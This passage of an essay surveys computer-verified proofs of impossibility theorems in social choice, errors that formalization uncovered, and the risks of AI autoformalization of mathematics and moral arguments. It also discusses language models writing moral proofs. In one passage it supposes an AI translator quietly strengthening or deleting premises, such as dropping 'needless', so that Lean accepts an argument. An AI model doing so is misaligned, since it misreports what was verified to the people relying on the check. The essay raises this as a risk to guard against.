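- **Independence:** If every voter ranks a and b in the same order in profile P as in profile Q, the group also ranks them in the same order in P as in Q.

Arrow's theorem is that, with finitely many voters and at least three options, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions. In a dictatorship, the group always adopts one particular voter's preferences. Majority voting is exempt from the theorem only because it sometimes fails to produce a ranking. The points system violates independence.

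### Gaps in the published proofs

Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* uses Isabelle to verify two proofs of the theorem, both by John Geanakoplos. Each takes about a page in print and 300 to 350 lines in Isabelle. One needed only some extra detail, but the other had a gap. It relies on a lemma that the group treats all pairs of options alike, meaning that if each voter ranks a above b in one profile exactly when they rank c above d in another, then so does the group. The two pairs can overlap, and different overlaps need different arguments. Geanakoplos's 2001 report omitted every case in which an option comes first in one pair and second in the other. His 2005 article covered the case where the second pair is the first one reversed, but still omitted others, such as a above b in one profile and b above c in the other.

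A 2007 textbook chapter by Noam Nisan also left out the reversed pair. When Nipkow asked about it, Nisan replied that this case couldn't occur. It can't occur within a single profile, but the lemma compares two. Nipkow filled all these gaps, so the theorem still holds.

Some earlier errors were more serious. Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021), in *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, list published claims that were refuted by counterexamples, including Arrow's original statement of his theorem for more than three candidates. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) describes the mistakes that J. H. Blau found in Arrow's proofs as minor, but Arrow adjusted the theorem's conditions in response. Richard Routley complained in 1979 that the textbook proofs were invalid, and the 2021 list also includes his own extension of the theorem to infinitely many voters.

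### How a solver finds a theorem

Nipkow started from proofs that people had already written. In another method, the computer does most of the searching. Geist and Peters demonstrate it with two principles for methods that choose a single winner:

- **Majority:** If more than half of the voters rank an option first, it wins.
- **Strategyproofness:** No voter can get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

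The method has five steps:

1. Fix a small number of voters and options, here three of each. Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6³ = 216 profiles.
2. Turn the question into one about true and false. For each profile and option, there is a statement that this option wins at this profile, which makes 648 statements. The principles become 12,048 short conditions on them, such as "if the library wins here, the pool doesn't win there".
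3. Give the conditions to a SAT solver, the kind of program that Nitpick also uses. It decides whether any assignment of true and false meets them all. Such an assignment would be a voting method that satisfies the principles. In this case the solver reports in under a second that there is none.
4. Have another program extract a minimal contradictory set, meaning one that becomes consistent if any condition is removed. The program returned nine conditions about five profiles, few enough for Geist and Peters to turn them into an ordinary proof.
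5. Prove a lifting lemma, which extends the result to larger elections. It shows that a method satisfying the principles in a larger election would yield one that satisfies them in the small case.

The councillors' circle is enough to show why these principles conflict. If the library wins, councillor 2, who likes it least, can rank the pool first. The pool then has two of the three first places and wins, which councillor 2 prefers. If the park wins, councillor 3 can make the library win in the same way, and if the pool wins, councillor 1 can make the park win. This proof needs four profiles and seven conditions, so it is shorter than the one the program extracted. No condition can be removed from a minimal set, but a different set may be smaller.

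*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) introduced the approach. The paper uses two lemmas to reduce Arrow's theorem to the case of two voters and three options. One lemma removes an option by placing it last in every ranking, and the other removes a voter by making two voters always agree. Even this small case has 36 profiles and 6³⁶ possible methods, about 10²⁸. Tang and Lin's program built methods step by step and abandoned each one as soon as it broke a principle. In less than a second, it found that only two methods satisfy unanimity and independence, the dictatorships of voter 1 and voter 2. The reduction was essential. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that Umberto Grandi and Ulle Endriss tried to prove Arrow's theorem with a general first-order prover and succeeded only in minimal cases.

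Tang and Lin then dropped unanimity and found that only 94 methods satisfy independence, few enough to read through. Six of these each return a fixed ranking regardless of the votes. Another 84 each switch between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options. The remaining four are the two dictatorships and the two inverse dictatorships, which return the reverse of one voter's ranking. Tang and Lin used this list to form a conjecture, which they proved as a general theorem that implies Arrow's.

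Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, considered new results like this one more interesting than new proofs of old ones, and believed that nobody could have conjectured it without a computer. The result also helps explain Arrow's theorem, because it shows that independence excludes almost every voting rule even without assuming unanimity.

### A search through a million combinations

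Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, also automated the choice of principles. Their subject was how to rank sets of objects when you will receive one object from the set but can't control which. Voters face this problem when they consider whether to misreport their preferences in an election that may end in a tie. Two natural principles are:

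- **Dominance:** Adding an object that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- **Independence:** If one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse this.

Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that these principles conflict if there are at least six objects. Number the objects from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The two principles imply that a set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members. The proof then runs as follows:

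1. Suppose {3} is better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}, so {3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. This violates dominance, because 2 is better than everything in the smaller set.
2. So {2, 5} is at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}.
3. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}, so {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. This violates dominance too, because 5 is worse than everything in the smaller set.

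Geist and Endriss took 20 principles from the literature and searched all of their roughly one million combinations, with up to eight objects. They found 84 impossibility theorems, some known and some new. In each theorem, removing any principle or reducing the number of objects eliminates the contradiction. One contradictory combination consists of four principles that three economists published in 2000 as the exact characterization of a decision rule. Ritxar Arlegi corrected their claim in 2003 but did not notice that no ranking satisfies all four.

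Tang and Lin needed new lemmas for each theorem, but Geist and Endriss proved a single lifting theorem that covers all 20 principles. It applies to any principle with a certain grammatical form. Such a principle can generalize about all objects and sets, but it can require an object of some kind to exist only within a set already mentioned. Principles of this form remain true when we remove objects, whereas "there are at least three objects" may become false.

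### Voting with lotteries

Chatterjee and Sen expected these methods to be of little use for voting rules that involve chance, because probabilities can take infinitely many values. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by using an SMT solver, which can handle inequalities between real numbers as well as true-or-false choices.

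Chance is attractive because of another famous result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a method without chance is strategyproof and can elect any of three or more options, it is a dictatorship. Choosing the dictator by lot would at least treat the voters equally. Brandl and colleagues therefore studied methods that turn a profile, in which voters may be indifferent between options, into a lottery over the options. They considered four principles:

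- **Anonymity:** Renaming the voters doesn't change the lottery.
- **Neutrality:** Renaming the options changes only the names in the lottery.
- **Efficiency:** No other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one.
- **Strategyproofness:** No voter can get a better lottery by misreporting their preferences.

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, so "better" needs a definition. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q for a voter if, for every option x, p is at least as likely as q to produce something the voter likes at least as much as x. It is better if q is not also at least as good as p. Many lotteries are incomparable by this standard, so few changes count as improvements, which makes efficiency and strategyproofness relatively weak requirements. Even so, Brandl and colleagues proved that no method satisfies all four principles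 if there are at least four voters and four options.

Random serial dictatorship shows how a reasonable method can fail. It puts the voters in random order, and each in turn strikes out every remaining option except their favourites. Take these four voters:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | – | b, d |
| 2 | b, d | – | a, c |
| 3 | a, d | b | c |
| 4 | b, c | a | d |

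The method gives a and b a probability of 7/24 each, and c and d 5/24 each. Tossing a coin between a and b would be more efficient. Every voter would still have a one-half chance of getting a favourite, and voters 3 and 4 would no longer risk their worst option.

Random serial dictatorship satisfies the other three principles. The maximal lotteries method violates only strategyproofness, and serial dictatorship in a fixed order violates only anonymity. Brandl and colleagues left open whether the theorem needs neutrality. It does need to allow voters to be indifferent between options, because if every voter ranks the options strictly, picking a voter at random and electing their favourite satisfies all four principles.

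Four voters and four options allow 31,640,625 profiles, or 60,865 if profiles that differ only in the names of voters and options count as one. Even 60,865 was too many for the solver, so Brandl and colleagues started from the profile in the table and added only profiles that a short series of small misreports could produce. The solver found a contradiction within minutes, and the researchers narrowed the contradiction down to 94 conditions on 47 profiles.

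Nobody had verified the program that generated these conditions, and people could not realistically check the solver's output. In *Verifying Randomised Social Choice*, Eberl describes rebuilding the proof in Isabelle. Isabelle derived the conditions from the definitions of the principles and could refute them automatically in about eight seconds, but Eberl also wanted a proof that people could follow. He guessed intermediate results, for example that some option has probability zero at a certain profile. Because the conditions contradict each other, every guess was provable, including the useless ones, so he kept those that followed from only a few conditions and simplified the rest of the proof. The final version has about 400 lines and doesn't use the solver.

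Isabelle verifies the theorem but not the accompanying prose. Eberl's article says that 471,956 profiles differ in more than names, but a direct count confirms that the number is 60,865. The proof does not depend on either number.

### An error in the lifting step

The theorem extends from four voters to ten. If a method for ten voters satisfied the principles, we could use it for four voters by adding six who are indifferent between all the options. The resulting method would also satisfy the principles, but the theorem shows that no method for four voters does.

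Eberl found that Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Warut Suksompong had misused this step in an earlier, peer-reviewed article. They had claimed a weaker theorem, which adds the principle that if every voter has a single favourite, the method must pick a voter at random and elect that voter's favourite. Their proof for four voters and four options was correct. But once we add voters who are indifferent between all the options, some voters have no single favourite, so the added principle doesn't apply to the enlarged profile. The reduced method may therefore violate that principle, in which case the four-voter result doesn't rule it out.

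The article had covered lifting in one paragraph because lifting is usually routine. Brandl and his co-authors published a correction that also assumes the method ignores completely indifferent voters. Their original claim was true even without the added assumption, because the later theorem about the four principles implies that claim.

Geist and Peters's lifting lemma for the majority example has a smaller gap of this kind. They reduce the number of options by placing a dummy option last in every ranking, but they don't show that the dummy never wins. If it did, the reduced method would have no winner. Strategyproofness and majority together rule this out. Suppose the dummy wins, and two of the three voters then move the library to the top of their rankings, one after the other. After the second move, the library has a majority and wins. One of these two voters has therefore replaced the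 dummy with an option they prefer, which violates strategyproofness.

### Seats for parties

*The Incompatibility of Strategy-Proofness and Representation in Party-Approval Multi-Winner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem about committees. Each voter approves one or more parties, and a party can win several seats. The paper shows that anonymity and strategyproofness conflict with a weak principle of representation. With six voters and three seats, this principle gives a party a seat if at least two voters approve only that party.

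Suppose two voters approve only the Liberals, one approves only the Greens, and a fourth approves both. The Liberals are guaranteed a seat. If the fourth voter pretends to approve only the Greens, the Greens are guaranteed one too. A strategyproof method must therefore give the fourth voter at least two members from approved parties when they vote honestly. Other profiles add similar requirements, and a SAT solver showed that no method can meet them all with six voters, four parties and three seats. Isabelle replayed the solver's proof through its own kernel and verified the extension to larger elections, including the step that was wrong in the earlier article.

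### Verifying what a method achieves

An impossibility theorem doesn't show which voting method to use, so Holliday and colleagues built a Lean library for proving what particular methods achieve. They tested it on Split Cycle, a method in which one option defeats another if a majority prefers it and the margin is larger than the smallest margin in every majority cycle that contains them both. The undefeated options win.

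In the councillors' circle, every margin is one vote, so no option defeats another and all three tie. If councillor 2 moves the pool to last place, the circle disappears and the library defeats the park, even though no councillor has changed their mind about which of those two is better. Split Cycle therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, as the points system does.

Holliday and colleagues verified three advantages of Split Cycle. A candidate who beats every other head to head is the only winner, and a winner who moves up in some voters' rankings still wins. The method also limits the effect of clones, a group of candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. Removing a clone doesn't affect which non-clones win or whether any clone wins, though it can change which clone wins.

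The work in Lean revealed that a draft paper on Split Cycle had left out some assumptions, such as that certain sets are not empty. It also showed that other assumptions were unnecessary. The draft had assumed that voters rank all candidates from best to worst, but most of the proofs work for any preferences in which nobody prefers both x to y and y to x.

### What carries over to ethics

A search like Geist and Endriss's could help moral philosophers, who usually test a handful of principles at a time. A complete list of the contradictory combinations would show them which sets of principles they can hold consistently.

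The main technical obstacle is the lifting step. Many of Arrhenius's conditions require that *some number* of excellent lives be enough to outweigh something else. In a model with at most ten people, such a condition can fail just because the required number is eleven, so a contradiction there doesn't show that the conditions conflict in larger populations. Geist and Endriss's lifting theorem doesn't cover these conditions, because they require something to exist outside any set already mentioned. Someone would have to find a different reduction or prove the general case by hand, as Parent and Benzmüller did for infinite rankings.

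Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to some moral theories, because it covers only methods that use rankings, with no information about how much anyone gains or loses. A utilitarian who could measure the councillors' welfare would add up their gains from the library, the park and the pool, and get a ranking without a circle or a dictator. The theorem is a problem for people who think such measurements are impossible, or that a fair procedure shouldn't depend on them.

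A town can also choose a voting method to suit its own purposes. If it worries most about similar candidates splitting the vote, it can adopt Split Cycle and accept the loss of independence, while a neighbouring town chooses differently. People who disagree about whether a huge population of barely happy people would be better than a small, flourishing one can't settle the question this way if they think it has a correct answer.

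## Whether the formal version says what the original said

In most of the cases so far, people translated the arguments into formal language by hand. Autoformalization, in which an AI system does the translating, is now common in mathematics. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that a badly run rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. Philosophers who want to use these systems can learn from what has gone wrong in mathematics, where it should be easier to judge whether a translation is faithful.

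### The OpenAI manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of computing. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error.

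The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, sets out four questions to ask before trusting such code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the full list, which comes to this:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

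Computers can do most of the work on the last three. Compiling can still be a problem. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blogger could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a special checking tool for code that may be misleading, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

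No such tool can check whether a formal statement means the same as the original. Suppose someone writes in Lean that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

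A Lean expert would notice that mistake at once, but other statements are too long to check by eye. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right. A slip in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, and therefore unprovable, but a slip that made the theorem easier to prove would not have prevented a proof.

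For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. The Xena post gives no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail, but for many of the manuscripts, nobody had yet run all the tests.

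### Proving a theorem and translating a text

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two easily confused tasks. The first is to prove a theorem that someone has already translated correctly, using a prose proof as a guide. The second is to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning. An AI system can succeed at the first task even if the prose proof is wrong.

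They demonstrated this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their prose proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who heard only that the proof had passed would wrongly conclude that the prose argument was correct.

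Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI released a prose proof and a Lean proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the prose proof limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest lemma in the Lean proof needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The two proofs also use different methods to limit the effect of pressure at one point. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger lemma has to check the prose, because Lean hasn't verified that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct.

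### A mistranslation that Lean accepts

Translating a whole text is harder. One of their examples comes to this:

1. A textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers.
2. It defines r as 1/(n + 1).
3. It remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

There is no such number n, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. So r isn't defined either, and the remark is about nothing. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses it makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean proves the equation. In the free logic that Oppenheimer and Zalta used for Anselm's argument, the same equation would be false, because it contains a description that refers to nothing.

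To translate such a passage faithfully, an AI system has to determine whether the definition refers to anything. That is obvious here, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can get every case right for definitions of this kind based on polynomial equations with at least nine unknowns. This translation problem is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, and even a machine given all the answers to it could not solve the translation problem. More complicated definitions make the problem harder still, without limit.

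This result is about a translator that must always give an answer and never make a mistake. Human translators can't meet that standard either, and most texts don't contain definitions like these. The result also assumes that the translator must either translate the passage as it stands or refuse. A translator could instead write "if there is such a number, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", without knowing whether there is one. This departs from the textbook, which takes the number for granted, but it is more useful for checking an argument because it makes a hidden assumption explicit.

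Ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem in practice. In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book. They also report that a Lean user who looked through the formalized statements could not find one without a fatal error.

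Researchers are trying to detect such errors automatically. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, sort the errors into 28 kinds. One kind comes from subtraction in Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 = 0. They also trained a model to judge whether a translation matches its original, and it scored 0.88 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The model is accurate enough to help a human reviewer, but not to replace one when a whole argument depends on a single premise.

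### How an agent formalizes an economics paper

Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describes a system for researchers in economics and computer science who don't know Lean. The user gives an AI agent a paper, and the work then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The agent lists the paper's definitions and theorems and draws a graph of which results depend on which.
2. It writes Lean versions of them in a short file, without proofs, so that a reader has only this file to compare with the paper.
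3. A language model that hasn't seen the paper translates the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematical notation. Another compares the result with the original and flags doubtful cases.
4. The agent writes the proofs, sometimes working for many hours without help, and Lean checks them.
5. The agent reports any added assumptions, mistakes in the paper and departures from its proofs.
6. A person compares the original and Lean statements side by side on a dashboard and records whether they match.

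By July 2026, the system had fully formalized 20 papers and partly formalized four more. The formalizations total almost a million lines of Lean, and Garg wrote none of those lines. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. At list prices, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000.

The process revealed no fatal mistakes, but it did reveal small errors, unstated assumptions and true theorems with faulty proofs. For example, one theorem about rating systems holds only if no product's chance of a good rating is exactly 0 or 1, a condition missing from the paper.

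People have barely begun the final step, human review. By Garg's figures, the 20 finished papers contain 704 statements to review, and people had reviewed ten, all from the same paper. Most intended users can't read enough Lean to review them. Garg prints the code that defines Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, and admits finding it hard to tell whether the code is right. The automatic checks all use the same AI system that wrote the translations, so it may repeat its own mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues add that translating back into prose helps only if that translation is faithful too.

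### When people disagree about the meaning

A mathematician who reviews one of these statements usually knows what a correct translation would be, but philosophers often don't agree on that. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) defines formalization relative to a criterion for when two expressions mean the same, and distinguishes this criterion from whatever test a computer can run in its place. In mathematics, the main problem is the lack of a good enough test, while with words like "good", "right" and "cause", people may disagree about the criterion itself.

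Suppose two companies each release enough poison into a river to kill all the fish, and the fish die. A lawyer argues that a company owes compensation only for harm it caused, that neither company caused the deaths, and that neither therefore owes anything. On one common definition, a company caused the deaths only if the fish would have lived without its poison. The fish would have died anyway, so neither company caused the deaths and the lawyer's conclusion follows. On another definition, a company caused the deaths if it released enough poison to kill the fish and the fish then died. Under this definition, both companies caused the deaths and the argument fails.

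An AI system that adopted the first definition could produce a valid Lean proof that the companies owe nothing. The people who live by the river would have no reason to accept this conclusion, because it depends on translating the argument with a definition they reject.

Mathematics has had disputes of this kind too. In Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. The formula fails for a solid with a hole through it, like a picture frame, and nineteenth-century mathematicians argued about whether such a solid was really a polyhedron. They could settle the matter by choosing a definition, because a theorem about solids without holes is still interesting to someone who prefers the wider meaning. The dispute about the river is harder to settle this way, because it has to end in a decision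 about whether the companies must pay.

The translator can also leave "caused" undefined and add a premise that a company didn't cause the deaths if the fish would have died without its poison. The proof then works for any meaning of "caused" that makes the premises true, and opponents can reject the new premise without disputing the translation. Arrhenius's impossibility theorem likewise leaves "better" undefined and only lists conditions that the ranking of populations has to meet. Leaving a disputed word undefined greatly weakens the objection that formalizing it settles the dispute in advance.

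The same technique can reveal an argument that uses one word in two senses. The translator writes "caused₁" in the premise about compensation and "caused₂" in the premise about the fish. The proof then fails without an added premise that whoever caused₁ the deaths also caused₂ them. A critic might deny that premise if "caused₁" is about moral responsibility and "caused₂" is about what would have happened otherwise.

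Even an undefined symbol involves some choice about meaning. The translator has to decide whether "good" means simply good or good *for* someone. The Isabelle version of Gewirth's argument used an "ought" that doesn't vary from person to person, so it couldn't express Williams's objection that my reasons need not be yours. The choice of logic can also matter, which is why Benzmüller checked whether his proofs about Gödel's argument used terms that Gödel's logic can't express.

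### Is it progress to make the choice explicit?

Defenders of formalization can accept all this and reply that every reader of the lawyer's argument has to interpret "caused" somehow, usually without noticing. A formal version at least makes the choice explicit, so others can object to it. This happened in practice with the missing assumption about ratings, and also when Fuenmayor and Benzmüller discovered that an argument about climate engineering needed an extreme rule of precaution.

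But an explicit premise helps only if somebody examines it. Singh printed the definition that made every well-formed maxim prohibited and ran eight tests on the formalization, but none revealed the problem. Garg's system makes every statement available for review, but people have reviewed only about one in seventy. If AI systems produce formal arguments much faster than people can read them, most of the choices in those arguments will be public but unexamined.

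In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says that his belief in claims verified in Lean is basically an appeal to authority. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who won't accept a claim unless compelled to. Lean can replace a sceptic who doubts that a step follows, but not one who asks what the prover means by "caused".

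AI translation also creates a risk that is greater in philosophy than in mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues describe a system that keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If the theorem and its definitions are fixed and no new axioms are allowed, these revisions can change the proof but not what it proves. In a philosophical argument, the premises also have to be translated, so the system may change them too. If asked to make the argument about factory farming valid, it could delete "needless" from the premise that causing needless suffering is wrong. Lean would accept the result, and the original argument would seem to have been verified.

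For the same reason, a proof of a moral argument is weaker evidence of a good translation than the proof of Axiom's theorem was. Mathematicians already believed that the classification of finite simple groups was true, and a careless definition would probably have made it unprovable. Nobody knows in advance whether a disputed moral argument is valid, and a translator can make almost any argument valid by strengthening a premise.

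A partial safeguard is to settle the translation of the premises before looking for a proof, and to have someone who rejects the conclusion check it, since that person has the most reason to notice a premise that has become too strong. Consulting the author also helps. Of Garg's 20 finished papers, 14 are Garg's own, and Zalta confirmed the contradiction that Kirchner found in Zalta's theory. This check isn't available for Nakamura's encoding of what Spinoza meant by an attribute.

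When translating an argument takes little effort, philosophers don't have to settle for a single formal version. Mensfelt and colleagues point out that one informal expression can have several correct formalizations, and an AI system could write out the lawyer's argument under each serious account of causation. If the argument were valid under some accounts but not others, the two sides would know that agreeing on the rule about compensation won't settle the case. They would still have to argue about what a cause is, or whether a company should pay only for harm it caused.

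## Language models as authors and judges of moral arguments

Besides translating moral arguments, language models can write, repair and judge them. Researchers have tried all three, sometimes using a prover to check the logic and sometimes relying only on another model's assessment.

### A model and a solver in a loop

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system called Logic-Explainer. A language model explains why an action is wrong. A symbolic solver, a program that applies rules of logic, then tests whether the verdict follows from the explanation. If it doesn't, the model revises the explanation and the solver checks again, for up to three rounds.

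Suppose the verdict is that Tom acted wrongly when he read his sister's diary, and the model gives this explanation:

1. Tom read his sister's diary.
2. A diary is private.
3. Many diaries have a lock.

The solver can't derive the verdict, because nothing here connects privacy with wrongness. The model then adds that reading people's private writing without their permission is wrong, and that Tom had no permission. The solver can now derive the verdict. The proof doesn't use the sentence about locks, so the system can drop that sentence.

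Quan and colleagues compared the system with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. They found that the solver made explanations more valid and complete, and that refinement made the model better at identifying which moral rule an action broke. Refinement also reduced redundancy by 82% in one set of tests and 72.1% in another, but some of that reduction only removed redundancy the system itself had added, because its explanations started out more redundant than the chain-of-thought ones.

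The loop has the same weakness as AI translation, because a strong enough premise makes any explanation valid. If the model began with the verdict that Tom wronged his sister by reading her published novel, it could add the premise that reading anything a relative has written is wrong, and the solver would accept the proof.

Later systems address other weaknesses. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) focuses on preserving an explanation's meaning when a model translates it for a prover. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) treats the logic as an adjustable setting and draws on LogiKEy, the framework for experimenting with deontic logics. Being able to change the logic should help with moral explanations, because standard deontic logic turns an ordinary duty to make amends into a contradiction.

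### Three impossibility proofs from Claude

Proving impossibility theorems looks like a good task for a language model, because a prover can check the result and the theorem is useful even to people who disagree about which principle to give up. A blogger asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for new impossibility proofs in ethics in three sessions with different guidance. The blogger checked the proofs only quickly for errors and mainly considered whether they were interesting.

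One proof concerned Arrhenius's theorems about populations. People who are unsure which moral theory is right might weight each theory and combine them, and Claude argued that the combined view can't satisfy Arrhenius's conditions either. The blogger found this somewhat interesting but fairly obvious. Elliott Thornley, whose own theorems extend Arrhenius's to choices under risk, agreed that it was obvious. Arrhenius's result applies to every ranking of populations, including one reached by combining theories. Thornley added that Arrhenius's later theorems don't require a complete and transitive ranking.

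In another proof, Claude argued that any view that gives weight to both total welfare and the most serious complaint any individual could make must either violate transitivity or reduce to a single scale. The blogger judged this uninteresting because the result followed from the definition of minimizing complaints alone, so the part about welfare was irrelevant.

In the remaining proof, Claude showed that five axioms for how an aligned AI agent should behave cannot all hold together. This was a special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen imagined two people and one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide about his own reading,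 then nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the other man reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer that the prude read it rather than the other man, so the ranking is circular. The reasoning is the same whether the ranking is society's, as in Sen's theorem, or an aligned AI's.

Thornley also found faults in how Claude had written the proofs. The one about moral uncertainty introduced an axiom called Agreement and never used it. Claude nearly acknowledged this in the text, then tried to defend the axiom, and finally wrote that the impossibility holds without it. Another proof, which Thornley did not check in full, was about populations. One of its axioms required the combined view to rank any two populations that differ by at most "some fixed bounded amount", followed by "e.g." and examples. Thornley pointed out that any two populations differ by some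 bounded amount, and objected to the use of "e.g." in a formal axiom.

The vague axiom could mean that one bound applies to every pair of populations, or only that each pair has its own bound. On the second reading, the view has to rank all populations, which is a much stronger demand. Thomas found a similar confusion in Arrhenius's proof of the sixth theorem, so human authors make this mistake too. Claude would have had to choose a reading to enter the axiom in Lean, because Lean can't express vague wording such as "e.g."

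A computer could also have caught the unused axiom, Agreement. When Geist and Endriss searched for theorems about ranking sets of objects, they kept a result only if removing any principle eliminated the contradiction, and this theorem would have failed that test. Judging that a theorem is obvious, or that Sen had already proved it, is much harder to automate. But Claude noticed, without further prompting, that the proof about complaints depended on a definition and that the one about AI agents was a special case of a known result. A system that generated dozens of proofs could use such remarks to discard the weakest, as the blogger suggested.

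The blogger didn't name the version of Claude. Thornley suspected from the wavering over Agreement that it had not used extended thinking, a mode in which a model reasons at length before answering, but he expected that mode to help only modestly. He had found language models surprisingly bad at philosophy, including parts that resemble mathematics, such as following an argument or inventing a counterexample. One explanation he considered is that models are trained on a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning and comparatively little bad mathematics.

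Models have since become far better at mathematics, but there is less evidence of a comparable change in philosophy. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) wrote in October that there were still no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem. He is still optimistic, because philosophical questions depend on one another across many areas, and AI agents can search them all, formalize published theories in bulk and look for counterexamples. This work doesn't require elegant prose or great originality, but somebody has to check that the formal versions are faithful, which people had barely begun to do in Garg's project.

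### Listing what matters in a dilemma

Most moral reasoning involves noticing what matters in a situation and weighing it, rather than constructing a proof. *MoReBench* tests this with 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis, written by professional philosophers. When leading models wrote free-form analyses, they satisfied only about 60–75% of the criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this result underrates the models. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might consider, whereas the models had to write a single answer, which naturally leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write rubrics too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading models covered 83.6–89.0% of what the philosophers had included, according to an automated judge.

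The models also listed many points that the philosophers had not. Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics on 100 cases, chosen because the philosophers' rubrics seemed to contain the most unique points. Across 11 models, they still counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Also, 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, though general criteria are presumably also easier to satisfy.

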